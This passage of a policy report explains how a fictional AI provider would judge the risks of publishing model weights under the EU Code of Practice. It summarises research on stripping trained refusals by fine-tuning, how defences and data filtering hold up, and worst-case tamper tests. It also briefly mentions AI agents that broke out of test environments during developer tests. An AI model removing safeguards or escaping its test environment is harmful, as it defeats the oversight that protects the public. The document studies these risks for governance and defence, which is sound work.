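The main objection to publishing the weights is that it can't be undone. The fictional provider could host its model for another year and still publish the weights afterwards, but if it publishes them now and discovers a serious danger next year, it can't go back to only hosting the model. Waiting delays the benefits to researchers and businesses, but that delay is usually less harmful than a mistake that makes a weapon easier to build.

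Publication also makes the mistake harder to discover. A provider that hosts its model may notice a customer probing thousands of computers for flaws, but it won't see someone doing the same with a private copy. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may realise a model was too dangerous to publish only after someone has misused it. They had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by July 2025, but did not take this as evidence of safety, since capabilities were advancing quickly.

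Many of the benefits, however, don't depend on the most dangerous capabilities. The cassava app uses a model small enough to fit on a phone. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and argued against treating them all alike. The case against publication is strongest for the few most capable models, which are also the ones covered by the Code's safety duties.

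### Two recent releases

Providers have continued to publish large models. Mistral, a French signatory of the Code, released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training had raised the model's scores in programming and cyber defence. Mistral has long presented openness as part of its mission, and in 2025 it linked open models to France's aim of AI sovereignty, according to Özcan and colleagues.

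If Large 4 carries systemic risk, Mistral has to consider whether the same training also made the model more useful to attackers, who can switch off its filters.

Z.ai, which has not signed the Code, released GLM-5.3 under its own licence. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* dates the release to 4 September 2026 and lists about 410,000 downloads, too many for a recall to work.

Commercial motives can matter as much as principle in the decision to publish a model. Özcan and colleagues explain that a developer may publish a model to make one kind of AI cheap and widespread, which encourages other companies to build on it and can increase demand for the developer's other products. Some developers also believe that public scrutiny is better than internal testing at finding safety problems. A risk assessment should test that belief. Outsiders may find a flaw in published weights, but the developer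 can't repair every copy.

### Comparing a release with what is already available

A provider may argue that publishing its model would make little difference because attackers already have something similar. This is the *marginal-risk* argument, and it rests on a simple subtraction:

marginal risk = risk if the provider releases the model − risk if it does not

The comparison is useful because a model's ability to explain a dangerous technique adds little risk if a search engine or an older model explains it just as well. Anthropic made this kind of argument about the Amazon finding. The researchers had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. The argument is convincing here because it concerns one result and Anthropic tested the alternatives. It would not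 justify giving everyone access to Mythos 5, which the company considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

The comparison must also account for how people get the models. An equally capable model behind an API is a poor baseline for published weights, because its provider can filter requests and close accounts. General benchmarks are also not enough to establish that two models pose the same risk. Özcan and colleagues contrast Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged in 2025 for potentially high weapons risk, with DeepSeek's open model R1, which scored higher on a combined benchmark. They admit that the benchmark did not match Anthropic's tests for weapons risk. R1's score therefore can't show that it offered the same help with weapons, or that publishing Opus 4's weights would have added no risk.

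A more serious problem arises when many providers use the argument one after another. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a cyberattack test and the fictional model 62, both without safeguards (invented figures). The difference is small, so the provider publishes. A competitor with a score of 64 can now say the same, and so can the next one at 66. After n releases, the increase is:

total increase = n × increase per release

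With five such releases a year, the best public score rises by 10 points a year, although no provider has added more than two. If models become dangerous at a score of 75, the eighth release will cross that threshold, and its provider will have as good an argument for releasing it as the first provider had.

The real baseline changes quickly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases between February and August 2026. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models are about four months behind closed ones on average, and notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

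The marginal risk of a single release is small if a competitor would publish an equally capable model anyway. But if the provider and the competitor both use this argument to justify releasing their models, together they raise the risk, and neither takes responsibility for the increase. A release can also bring forward the next one, because other developers learn from the published model and feel pressure to match it. An estimate of marginal risk has to include these effects.

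The fictional provider could avoid this problem by comparing its model with the open models available on a fixed date and keeping that date for later releases. It should move the date only if there is evidence that society has adapted, for instance because software companies have repaired the flaws that such models can find. Defences improve, so a capability that was dangerous in April may be less dangerous in December. The provider should therefore compare levels of risk as well as test scores.

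The Code leaves limited room for a moving baseline. A Signatory must show that each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and it cannot do so just by pointing to an equally risky competitor. A lighter procedure applies to a "similarly safe or safer model", which the Signatory compares with a reference model. But the Signatory must know the reference model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. GLM-5.3 would not be a suitable reference model merely because it is available for download.

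Small gains in capability could still add up under this procedure. Samwald and colleagues let a Signatory disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. If the new model later became the reference for another, that model could be slightly more capable again. To prevent this, the AI Office could ask Signatories to compare each new model with the first one in the chain.

The security exemption in Commitment 6 is more exposed to a rising baseline, because it does not require the public model to be safe. If open models stay about four months behind, the Code could stop requiring protection for today's leading hosted model by then. A release by a company that has never signed the Code could end a Signatory's duty to guard its weights. This is harmless only if the public model is more capable in every dangerous area, not just on average.

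### Options between hosting and publishing

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system instead of a simple choice between open and closed models. A provider would open a model as far as it can demonstrate that doing so is safe. Most models could stay fully open. For models that exceed a safety threshold but still have clear scientific value, they suggest two forms of limited access.

One is a verified-access programme, in which only researchers with checked credentials can download the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare it with biomedical archives such as the UK Biobank, which vets the people who want to use its data. Researchers get nearly all the freedom of an open model, but the programme is only as secure as its weakest participant. If 200 institutions each had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year (invented figures), the chance of at least one leak would be:

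1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

The programme may also be hard to reconcile with the Code. Weights that only vetted researchers can download are not publicly available, so the Code's security duties still apply. A Signatory must track every stored copy and prevent unauthorised copying to devices it doesn't manage. The fictional provider could probably do this with five laboratories that accept regular checks, but is unlikely to manage it with 200.

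The other option is a sandbox, in which researchers experiment with the model on protected servers. They never receive the raw weights, so they cannot lose a copy through carelessness. The provider can also end a project or repair the environment. However, researchers depend on the provider's rules and computing power, and those who want to criticise the company may prefer not to ask it for access.

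Both options cost money to run, and Özcan and colleagues think developers who believe in openness should be willing to pay. They also suggest helping people adopt existing open models instead of always publishing more powerful ones. They accept that some future models may not be safe at any tier of openness.

The fictional provider should first ask why it wants to publish the weights. If European customers fear losing access, it could place copies with a few European hosts under contracts that guarantee service and require the same filters and monitoring. If researchers want to study the model's internal workings, a sandbox may be enough. If small firms want a model they can run cheaply on their own machines, the provider could publish a smaller one, after assessing it too. Customers who want to run and modify the full model without anyone's permission would still need its weights.

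## Testing whether safeguards can be removed

Anyone who can change a model's weights can also try to remove its safeguards. Before the fictional provider publishes its model's weights, it has to find out which safeguards would remain in a downloaded copy and what a determined person could do with the copy after removing them.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Publishing a model's weights preserves only the safeguards that training has built into them. A downloaded model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, and it can still provide little information about dangerous subjects that were absent from its training data. Filters, account checks and monitoring are separate from the model and run on the host's systems, so the download does not include them.

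| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Further training can undo them |
| Suppression of knowledge after training, called *unlearning* | In the weights | Further training can bring the knowledge back |
| Knowledge left out of training | In the weights, as a gap | Users can teach the model the subject or give it documents |
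| Filters on inputs and outputs | In separate software | Users can run the model without them |
| Account checks, usage limits and monitoring | With the host | They don't apply to downloaded copies |

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to bring its answers closer to a set of examples. Anyone who has the weights can continue this process with other examples. Trained refusals are easy to undo because they mostly affect whether the model answers, while the knowledge behind the answer stays in place. Adding knowledge the model never had takes more work, since the attacker first needs suitable material. Defences can only make safeguards more laborious to remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

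Most people who want an unrestricted model can use one that someone else has made. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, points out that a skilled team can publish its altered version for ordinary users to download. A provider therefore has to consider what the most capable likely attacker could do, even if hardly any of its users have such skills.

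*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. This could also happen through the provider's API if customers can fine-tune the model there, but the provider's filters would still check the answers.

### Two ways to justify a release

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but sets no minimum, such as an amount of money an attacker would have to spend. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider's acceptance of a risk depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it. Samwald and colleagues ask providers to consider how far the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed or disabled it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. For models with published weights, any change will probably be a decline, because attack methods improve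 while downloaded copies may not be updated.

A provider can argue that its safeguards will hold or that the risk would be acceptable without them. If it relies on its safeguards, it must test them under strong attack. Otherwise, it can test them less thoroughly, but it must establish what the model can do after an attacker removes them and trains the model further.

Both arguments require much the same experiment, in which skilled testers fine-tune the model for harmful purposes. The provider has to measure how much effort it took to defeat the safeguards if it is arguing that they hold, or how dangerous the altered model is if it is arguing that the model is acceptable without them.

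The provider of a hosted model can reasonably rely on safeguards because it can repair them. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend assessing what a well-resourced outsider could make the model do by fine-tuning it, rather than assessing only the released version. This standard resembles the Code's rule that testers must match likely misusers. It becomes harder to meet as models improve, because a more capable model is more likely to be dangerous without its safeguards.

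### How well trained refusals hold

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of modification. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the models complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

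Every model's worst result was above 0.74. In smaller trials, a model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93, so these models were not protected by their size.

Five of the 21 models had defences that researchers had developed to make safeguards harder to remove. The most effective defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it also cut the model's score on the general knowledge test from about 45% to about 18%. The team also built 21 more defended models, using seven methods, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities.

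The limit on lost ability makes these results more convincing. Without it, one of Hossain and colleagues' attacks cut a model's general score from 59% to 18%, so the model would comply with almost any request but might not be much use. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why such defences erode under continued training, also counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and remains capable.

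Defences tend to do much worse in outside tests than in their developers' own. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights), but the best defences that other researchers have attacked lasted only several hundred. A provider that wants to rely on a model's refusals after publishing its weights would need much stronger evidence than anyone has yet produced.

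### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Filtering the training data looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some without text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, while a milder one used a small AI classifier late in training to keep flagged documents that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models' unrelated abilities did not noticeably decline.

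The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that had undergone unlearning. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the unlearning but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

This is still not much protection in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly €100 at an illustrative price of €3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that computing is cheap and suggest that good training material may be the real obstacle. Their material came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Dangerous material may be harder to obtain, but nobody has measured how much that would slow an attacker.

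Filtering also seems to work fairly well for a whole field of science, but less well for simple behaviour such as abusive language, which needs no specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues regard its usefulness for cybersecurity as an open question, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

Research in 2026 has looked for stronger forms of data filtering, including one that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to retrain a 1.8-billion-parameter model filtered this way as to retrain one that had undergone a leading form of unlearning. Document filtering raised the number only 1.5 times. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training compute.

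Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered the training data and also repeatedly suppressed medical knowledge during training. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. They measured how well the model predicted medical text, so the result doesn't show how much harder it would be to restore a dangerous skill.

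*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results for models that work with proteins instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing power to recover.

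Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rewrote the weights in mathematically equivalent forms, which left the models' answers unchanged but changed how quickly they learned. In one form, the filtered model learned the attacker's material about as fast as the original unfiltered model. In another, the unfiltered model learned it more slowly than the original filtered model.

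Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once this is taken into account. Their evidence is thin for such a broad claim, since they ran 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, and repeated each test only three times. On questions outside the attacker's material, the filtered model still scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, though with wide margins of error. But they do show that slow relearning in a provider's own test does not guarantee that every attack will be slow. Glarou and Jaggi's method needs the same kind of re-test before anyone relies on its factor of 20.

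### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI chose to examine what the model could do without safeguards. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

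In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers played this role using OpenAI's own training methods. They first produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities, then trained versions specifically for biology (with web browsing) and for hacking.

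On one biology test, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' baseline of 20%, so testing only the released version would have been misleading. But on OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the altered model beat the company's o3 model only once, by a single point, and OpenAI had rated o3 below High. Extra training barely improved the altered model's hacking, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

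OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

The test was demanding because the attackers had a leading developer's tools. But Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the danger because their training data was limited, their agent software was simple, and they did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. However, they compared the altered model with unaltered open models, which could overstate the risk that gpt-oss adds, since attackers could have improved the other models too.

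The study also suggests that light filtering may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. O'Brien and colleagues filtered far more strictly. A provider therefore can't assume that its filter is effective.

The study is now more useful as a method than as evidence about current models. Its finding that one 2025 model stayed below High can't support releasing a more capable model in late 2026. Few developers seem to have followed its example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

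### How tests understate the risk

A safeguard can look strong in a test because the attack used was too weak. Hossain and colleagues showed this by limiting an attack to 64 steps and making only 2% of its training data harmful. Under this weak attack, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every version of the two defences they tested this way scored 0.82 or higher. A provider that ran only the weak attack could truthfully report a large improvement that a stronger attack would erase.

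The effort put into a test also includes the variety of attacks tried. Most research on removing safeguards uses fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in other ways, and a defence against one may fail against another. Casper and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which combination of attacks is enough to estimate the worst case. Studies also measure effort in different units (steps, tokens, computing power or working time), which makes their results hard to compare.

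A narrow benchmark can hide what a model can do, or make it look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard four-option biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that models could guess this way, but even a good multiple-choice test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes two further methods, attacks by human experts and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Trials come closest to measuring how much the model would help an attacker, but they take longer and need volunteers. The paper calls the field of misuse evaluation methodologically immature.

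A model may also get a missing ability from text supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. Filtered models that knew little about the subject did well with these passages, which a closed-book test would not have shown. Adding a form of unlearning made it harder for the models to use the passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

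O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. This is convincing for a simple fact in a well-known paper, but less so for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining hundreds of papers. A model without background knowledge may be worse at such work, just as a layperson is worse than an expert at finding technical answers online. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. They also knew of no safeguard that still stops a model from using harmful documents after an attacker has altered the model.

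### The choice for the fictional provider

The fictional provider's model refuses dangerous requests, and the provider filters the inputs and outputs of its API. Suppose it did not filter the training data. It can't add that safeguard now without repeating most of a training run of 6×10^25 FLOP. If it releases the weights, people can run the model without the API filters, which leaves only the refusals. The evidence that refusals can be removed is too strong for the provider to rely on them, so it needs to show that the risk would be acceptable without any safeguards.

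Filtering the training data would have helped, but an outside attacker might still have been able to afford to undo its effect. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the number used to train their model. The same share of the fictional model's training compute is 3.3×10^22 FLOP, about one six-hundredth of the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. At the same cost per operation, and again at €3 per chip-hour, that would come to around €250,000, while the outside attacker described in the Code has up to €1 million. This is a rough extrapolation from a much smaller model, and the true cost could be lower if larger models need proportionally less retraining. The attacker would also have to pay for the training material.

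A worst-case test for the fictional model could work like this:

1. The provider forms one team for biology and one for cybersecurity, each with at least the skills and budget of the attackers in its risk scenarios.
2. Each team removes the refusals and trains the model further in its field, using several methods.
3. The teams give the altered models search tools, relevant documents and good agent software, then test them on long tasks as well as questions.
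4. Outside specialists try to improve on the results, because the provider's own staff may stop too soon.
5. The provider compares the best result in each field with the level of risk it has already defined as unacceptable, leaving a margin for attacks it did not think of.

OpenAI did not release its altered models. The fictional provider should guard its own just as closely and test them on isolated computers.

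Suppose the altered biology model stays well below the provider's limit but the altered hacking model exceeds it. The provider then can't justify publishing the weights, even if the original version reliably refuses harmful requests, because the Code requires every systemic risk to be acceptable. The provider can still offer the model through its API if tests show that its filters, account checks and monitoring keep the hacking risk acceptable. Appendix 3.3 requires thorough tests of these safeguards too, because that decision depends heavily on them.

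The provider could run the worst-case test while the model is available only through the API. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

If the provider decides to publish a smaller model instead, it should repeat the test on that model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. A smaller model is therefore more likely to pass, but its refusals will be just as easy to remove.

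## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable and reviewing the decision after release

A provider that has tested its model and estimated how many people use it still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code sets out the steps for this decision but largely lets the provider set the standard. The provider must write its standard into a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how it manages systemic risk. The Code requires the provider to approve this document at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

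### From a list of risks to a decision

The table follows one risk through the procedure, with invented details for the fictional provider.

| Step | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (Measure 2.1) | Lists possible risks, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic | Large-scale cyberattacks, which every Signatory must include |
| Scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Describes how the risk could become real | A criminal group uses the model to shut down a hospital's network and demands a ransom |
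| Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) | Traces the path from the model to the harm | The group gets access, defeats the safeguards, finds a flaw and locks the hospital's files |
| Estimation (Measure 3.4) | Estimates how likely and how severe the harm is | A 10% chance of at least one such attack in a year, with damage of €20–100 million |
| Acceptance (Measure 4.1) | Compares the results with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin | Acceptable through the API, not acceptable with published weights |

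Risk modelling brings the sources of risk together. In the hospital scenario, the form of release affects who gets access, and the model's abilities and tools affect whether the group finds a flaw. The damage depends on whether the hospital has usable backups. A weakness at one point may not matter if the attack fails at another. For example, removing the safeguards helps the group very little if the model can't find the flaw.

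The Code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as numbers. When there is little evidence, words often reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but two experts can agree that an attack is "unlikely" when one means a 1% chance and the other means 20%. A rough numerical range would expose the disagreement.

If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict the release, then repeat the steps. It must also judge the overall systemic risk, since several risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together.

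### Why the tiers are about capabilities

For each of the four mandatory risks, a Signatory has to define *risk tiers*, levels that it uses to decide whether the risk is acceptable and which safeguards to apply. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable, to be based on the model's capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. The Signatory may also use propensities, risk estimates or other measures.

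METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, gives an example tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

This design is in tension with the rest of the Code. A provider has to consider 13 sources of risk that mostly concern deployment, but it can define its tiers without using any of them. If it does so, a model with 10,000 users is in the same tier as an identical model with 10 million, and publishing the weights doesn't move the model to a higher tier.

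Deployment still affects the decision through the scenarios, the estimates and the safety margin. Suppose the fictional model scores 62 on a cyberattack test in its strongest hosted setup, and the tier that would make its release unacceptable starts at 75. The provider expects better agent software to add 5 points over the next year and cheaper computing power to add 6:

62 + 5 + 6 = 73

The hosted model stays just below the tier. For published weights, the provider also has to add the 8 points that its testers gained by fine-tuning the model, which brings the total to 81. (All these figures are invented, and the gains might not simply add up.)

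Basing tiers on capabilities has several advantages. A provider can measure capabilities before release and repeat the test later, whereas it can only guess how many criminals will use the model. The tiers also stay valid if someone steals the weights or a customer connects a new tool. And they make it harder for a provider to dismiss a dangerous ability by assuming that its customers will behave well.

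Companies were already familiar with the approach when the Code appeared. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. This familiarity made the rule easier to adopt, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are set at the right level.

The main weakness of capability tiers is that harm can increase while capabilities stay the same. In the break-ins that Anthropic reported, its models used basic methods, and the unexpected internet connection mattered more than their skill. A model's tier would also stay the same if twice as many people used a chat app that worsens its users' mental health.

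For such a risk, the Code lets the provider use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four mandatory risks. The fictional provider could, for instance, decide to restrict its app if a study linked the app to serious distress in more than 100 users a month. A limit on the number of people harmed would reflect both the size of the audience and the effect on each user.

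Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that developers must assess, but it is harder to judge because it often depends on how many people a model reaches. Testing whether a model can change one person's mind doesn't show what happens when it talks to millions. METR's template leaves the manipulation tier blank for developers to fill in, and Google describes its own manipulation threshold as exploratory.

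Measure 4.1 requires a provider to consider the results of its whole risk analysis, not only the capability tiers, and to justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. Capability tiers are a sensible first test, but a provider choosing between an API and published weights should also include the optional risk estimates. Otherwise its main criterion may lead to the same decision for both.

### A worked estimate

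For the hospital scenario, a simple estimate of misuse multiplies three numbers:

expected successes = users × share who are motivated misusers × chance that each succeeds

The fictional provider knows of 8 to 13 million users, so it assumes 10 million for the hosted model. It expects 200,000 people to download the weights if it publishes them. It assumes that misusers are more common among downloaders, because criminals have a reason to prefer a copy that nobody monitors. It also assumes that misusers succeed more often without filters. All the inputs are invented.

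| | Through the API | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Motivated misusers | 1 per million, or 10 people | 1 per 100,000, or 2 people |
| Chance of success for each | 1% | 20% |
| Expected successes in a year | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The downloaded weights have one-fiftieth of the users but four times the expected number of successful attacks. A provider that looked only at reach would wrongly conclude that they pose less risk.

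The result is fragile, though. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | API | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| The API has 40 million users | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 misusers per million API users | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A new jailbreak raises success through the API to 5% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Only 50,000 people download the weights | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Misusers are as rare among downloaders as among API users | 0.1 | 0.04 |
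| Success with the weights is only 4% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Success with the weights is 50% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A fourfold error in any one input is enough to remove the difference. The provider may know its user numbers more accurately than that, but it probably doesn't know the share of misusers to within a factor of ten. If each of the three inputs for the weights could be three times too high or too low, the estimate of 0.4 could be anything from about 0.015 to 10.8.

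The comparison also contains a less obvious mistake. It treats the API and the weights as alternatives, but the provider would keep its API after publishing the weights, and the ten misusers on the API could download a copy as well. If all ten did so and the two original downloaders were other people, there would be 12 misusers with a 20% chance each, or 2.4 expected successes. Some would lack the hardware or the skill. But even if only one of the ten switched and nobody else misused the weights, the total would be:

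9 × 1% + 1 × 20% = 0.29

This is still almost three times the figure for the API alone. The provider can therefore be fairly confident that publishing the weights raises this risk, unless open access helps defenders enough to offset the increase. It can be much less confident about the size of the increase.

The provider still has to decide how much risk is too much. METR's template cites, as one example of an overall limit, a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the provider applied this limit to attacks on hospitals, the chances of at least one success would be:

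API: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

Downloaded weights alone: 1 − 0.8^2 = 36%

The API narrowly passes. If it had 13 million users and the same share of misusers, there would be 13 misusers and a 12% chance that at least one succeeds, so the provider's uncertainty about its user numbers is enough to change the decision. The Code's safety margin is meant for cases like this. The provider should reduce the 1% success rate with better safeguards before relying on a result so close to the limit.

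An estimate like this is most useful for deciding which evidence to collect. Tests by skilled attackers can narrow the range for the chance of success, and accounts closed for misuse give some idea of how common misusers are. The provider has no comparable source for people who download the model, so it should report a range rather than a single figure.

### What the Model Report has to contain

The provider uses the Model Report to explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and how large the safety margins are. The report also describes how people use the model, how the provider expects them to use it, and how the provider plans to develop it over the next six months.

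Samwald and colleagues require providers to include enough raw material for an outsider to check their conclusions. For every relevant evaluation, the provider must explain how it ran and scored the test and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the provider from showing only its best examples, although five samples may be too few to reveal a rare failure.

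The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The fictional provider could take some of these from the worked estimate, such as growth beyond 10 million users, evidence of more than ten serious attackers a year, or a jailbreak that raises an attacker's chance of success above 1%. A vague condition like "a significant change in the threat landscape" would be much harder to apply later.

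The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it has given the Office an interim report with the main reasons for the release and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What a provider can see after release

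Measure 3.5 requires a Signatory to monitor the model for as long as it is on the market. The Code lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs and checks of known malware. A Signatory must consider them but can choose those that suit its model. A Signatory that uses the model in its own products must monitor it there too.

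What it can learn depends on how the model reaches people:

| Route | What the provider can see | What it can easily miss | How it can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Conversations, tool use and accounts, within privacy law | What users do with the answers elsewhere | Feedback forms, surveys and studies with users |
| API | Requests, function calls and traffic for each customer | Who the end-users are, and what happens after a function call | Incident clauses in contracts and talks with large customers |
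| Reseller | Whatever the contract entitles it to | Individual customers and the content of their requests | Shared logs, misuse alerts and regular usage reports |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing from privately run copies | Users, tools, removed safeguards and misuse | Public repositories, malware analysis, research and voluntary reports from hosts |

Suppose someone asks the model to help break into a hospital. In its own app, the provider could read the conversation and close the account. Through the API, it might see the same request without knowing which of the travel app's millions of users sent it. If a reseller keeps the logs, the provider may hear of the request only if the contract requires the reseller to alert it. If the attacker uses a downloaded copy, the provider may first learn of the attack from a police report that mentions the model, or may never learn of it.

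Contracts can give a provider some visibility into what happens to its model when a customer holds a private copy of the weights. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers with access to confidential weights to protect those weights and to notify the company immediately of any unauthorised access or disclosure. The notice must state when the incident happened and which model it affected. A provider that uses such a clause should also ask for reports of serious misuse, because a customer can misuse a model without leaking it.

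Few reports don't necessarily mean that a model is safe. Suppose the fictional provider would learn of 80% of the successful attacks through its API but only 10% of those with downloaded weights. With the base figures from the worked estimate, it should expect this many reports a year:

API: 0.1 × 80% = 0.08

Downloaded weights: 0.4 × 10% = 0.04

Publishing the weights would lead to four times as many attacks as the other form of release, but half as many reports. Anyone who compared the two by their recorded incidents would conclude that publishing the weights was safer.

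Published weights make one kind of monitoring easier, because any researcher can test the model without asking permission. For a hosted model, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The provider doesn't have to give evaluators access to similarly safe or safer models.

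### Changes that reopen the decision

The Code gives these examples of grounds for updating a Model Report under Measure 7.6:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per task.
- People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems.
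- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the original tests were materially wrong or out of date.

Not every new tool requires an update. If the fictional provider lets its app look up the weather, the justification will almost certainly still hold. If the provider lets the app send payments without asking the user, it needs a new assessment, because it presumably based the old one on a model that couldn't spend money.

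The provider would have to finish that assessment before it offered the payment feature. If the travel app's owner adds the feature instead, the provider has a reasonable time to finish the assessment after it finds out, and travellers may already be using the feature. The provider can shorten this delay by requiring large customers to tell it about such changes in advance.

Incidents at other companies matter too. If the fictional model is similar to the models that broke into real systems during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, the provider has to check whether its justification assumed that agents would stay inside their test environment.

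A provider must normally update its report on its most capable models on the market every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. One exception covers models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. That list doesn't include user numbers, so the fictional provider could perhaps rely on the exception even after its audience had doubled. But the doubling would probably be a material change in use, and it would breach the 10-million-user condition in the provider's own report. Either could require an update before the six months are up.

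### Reporting serious incidents

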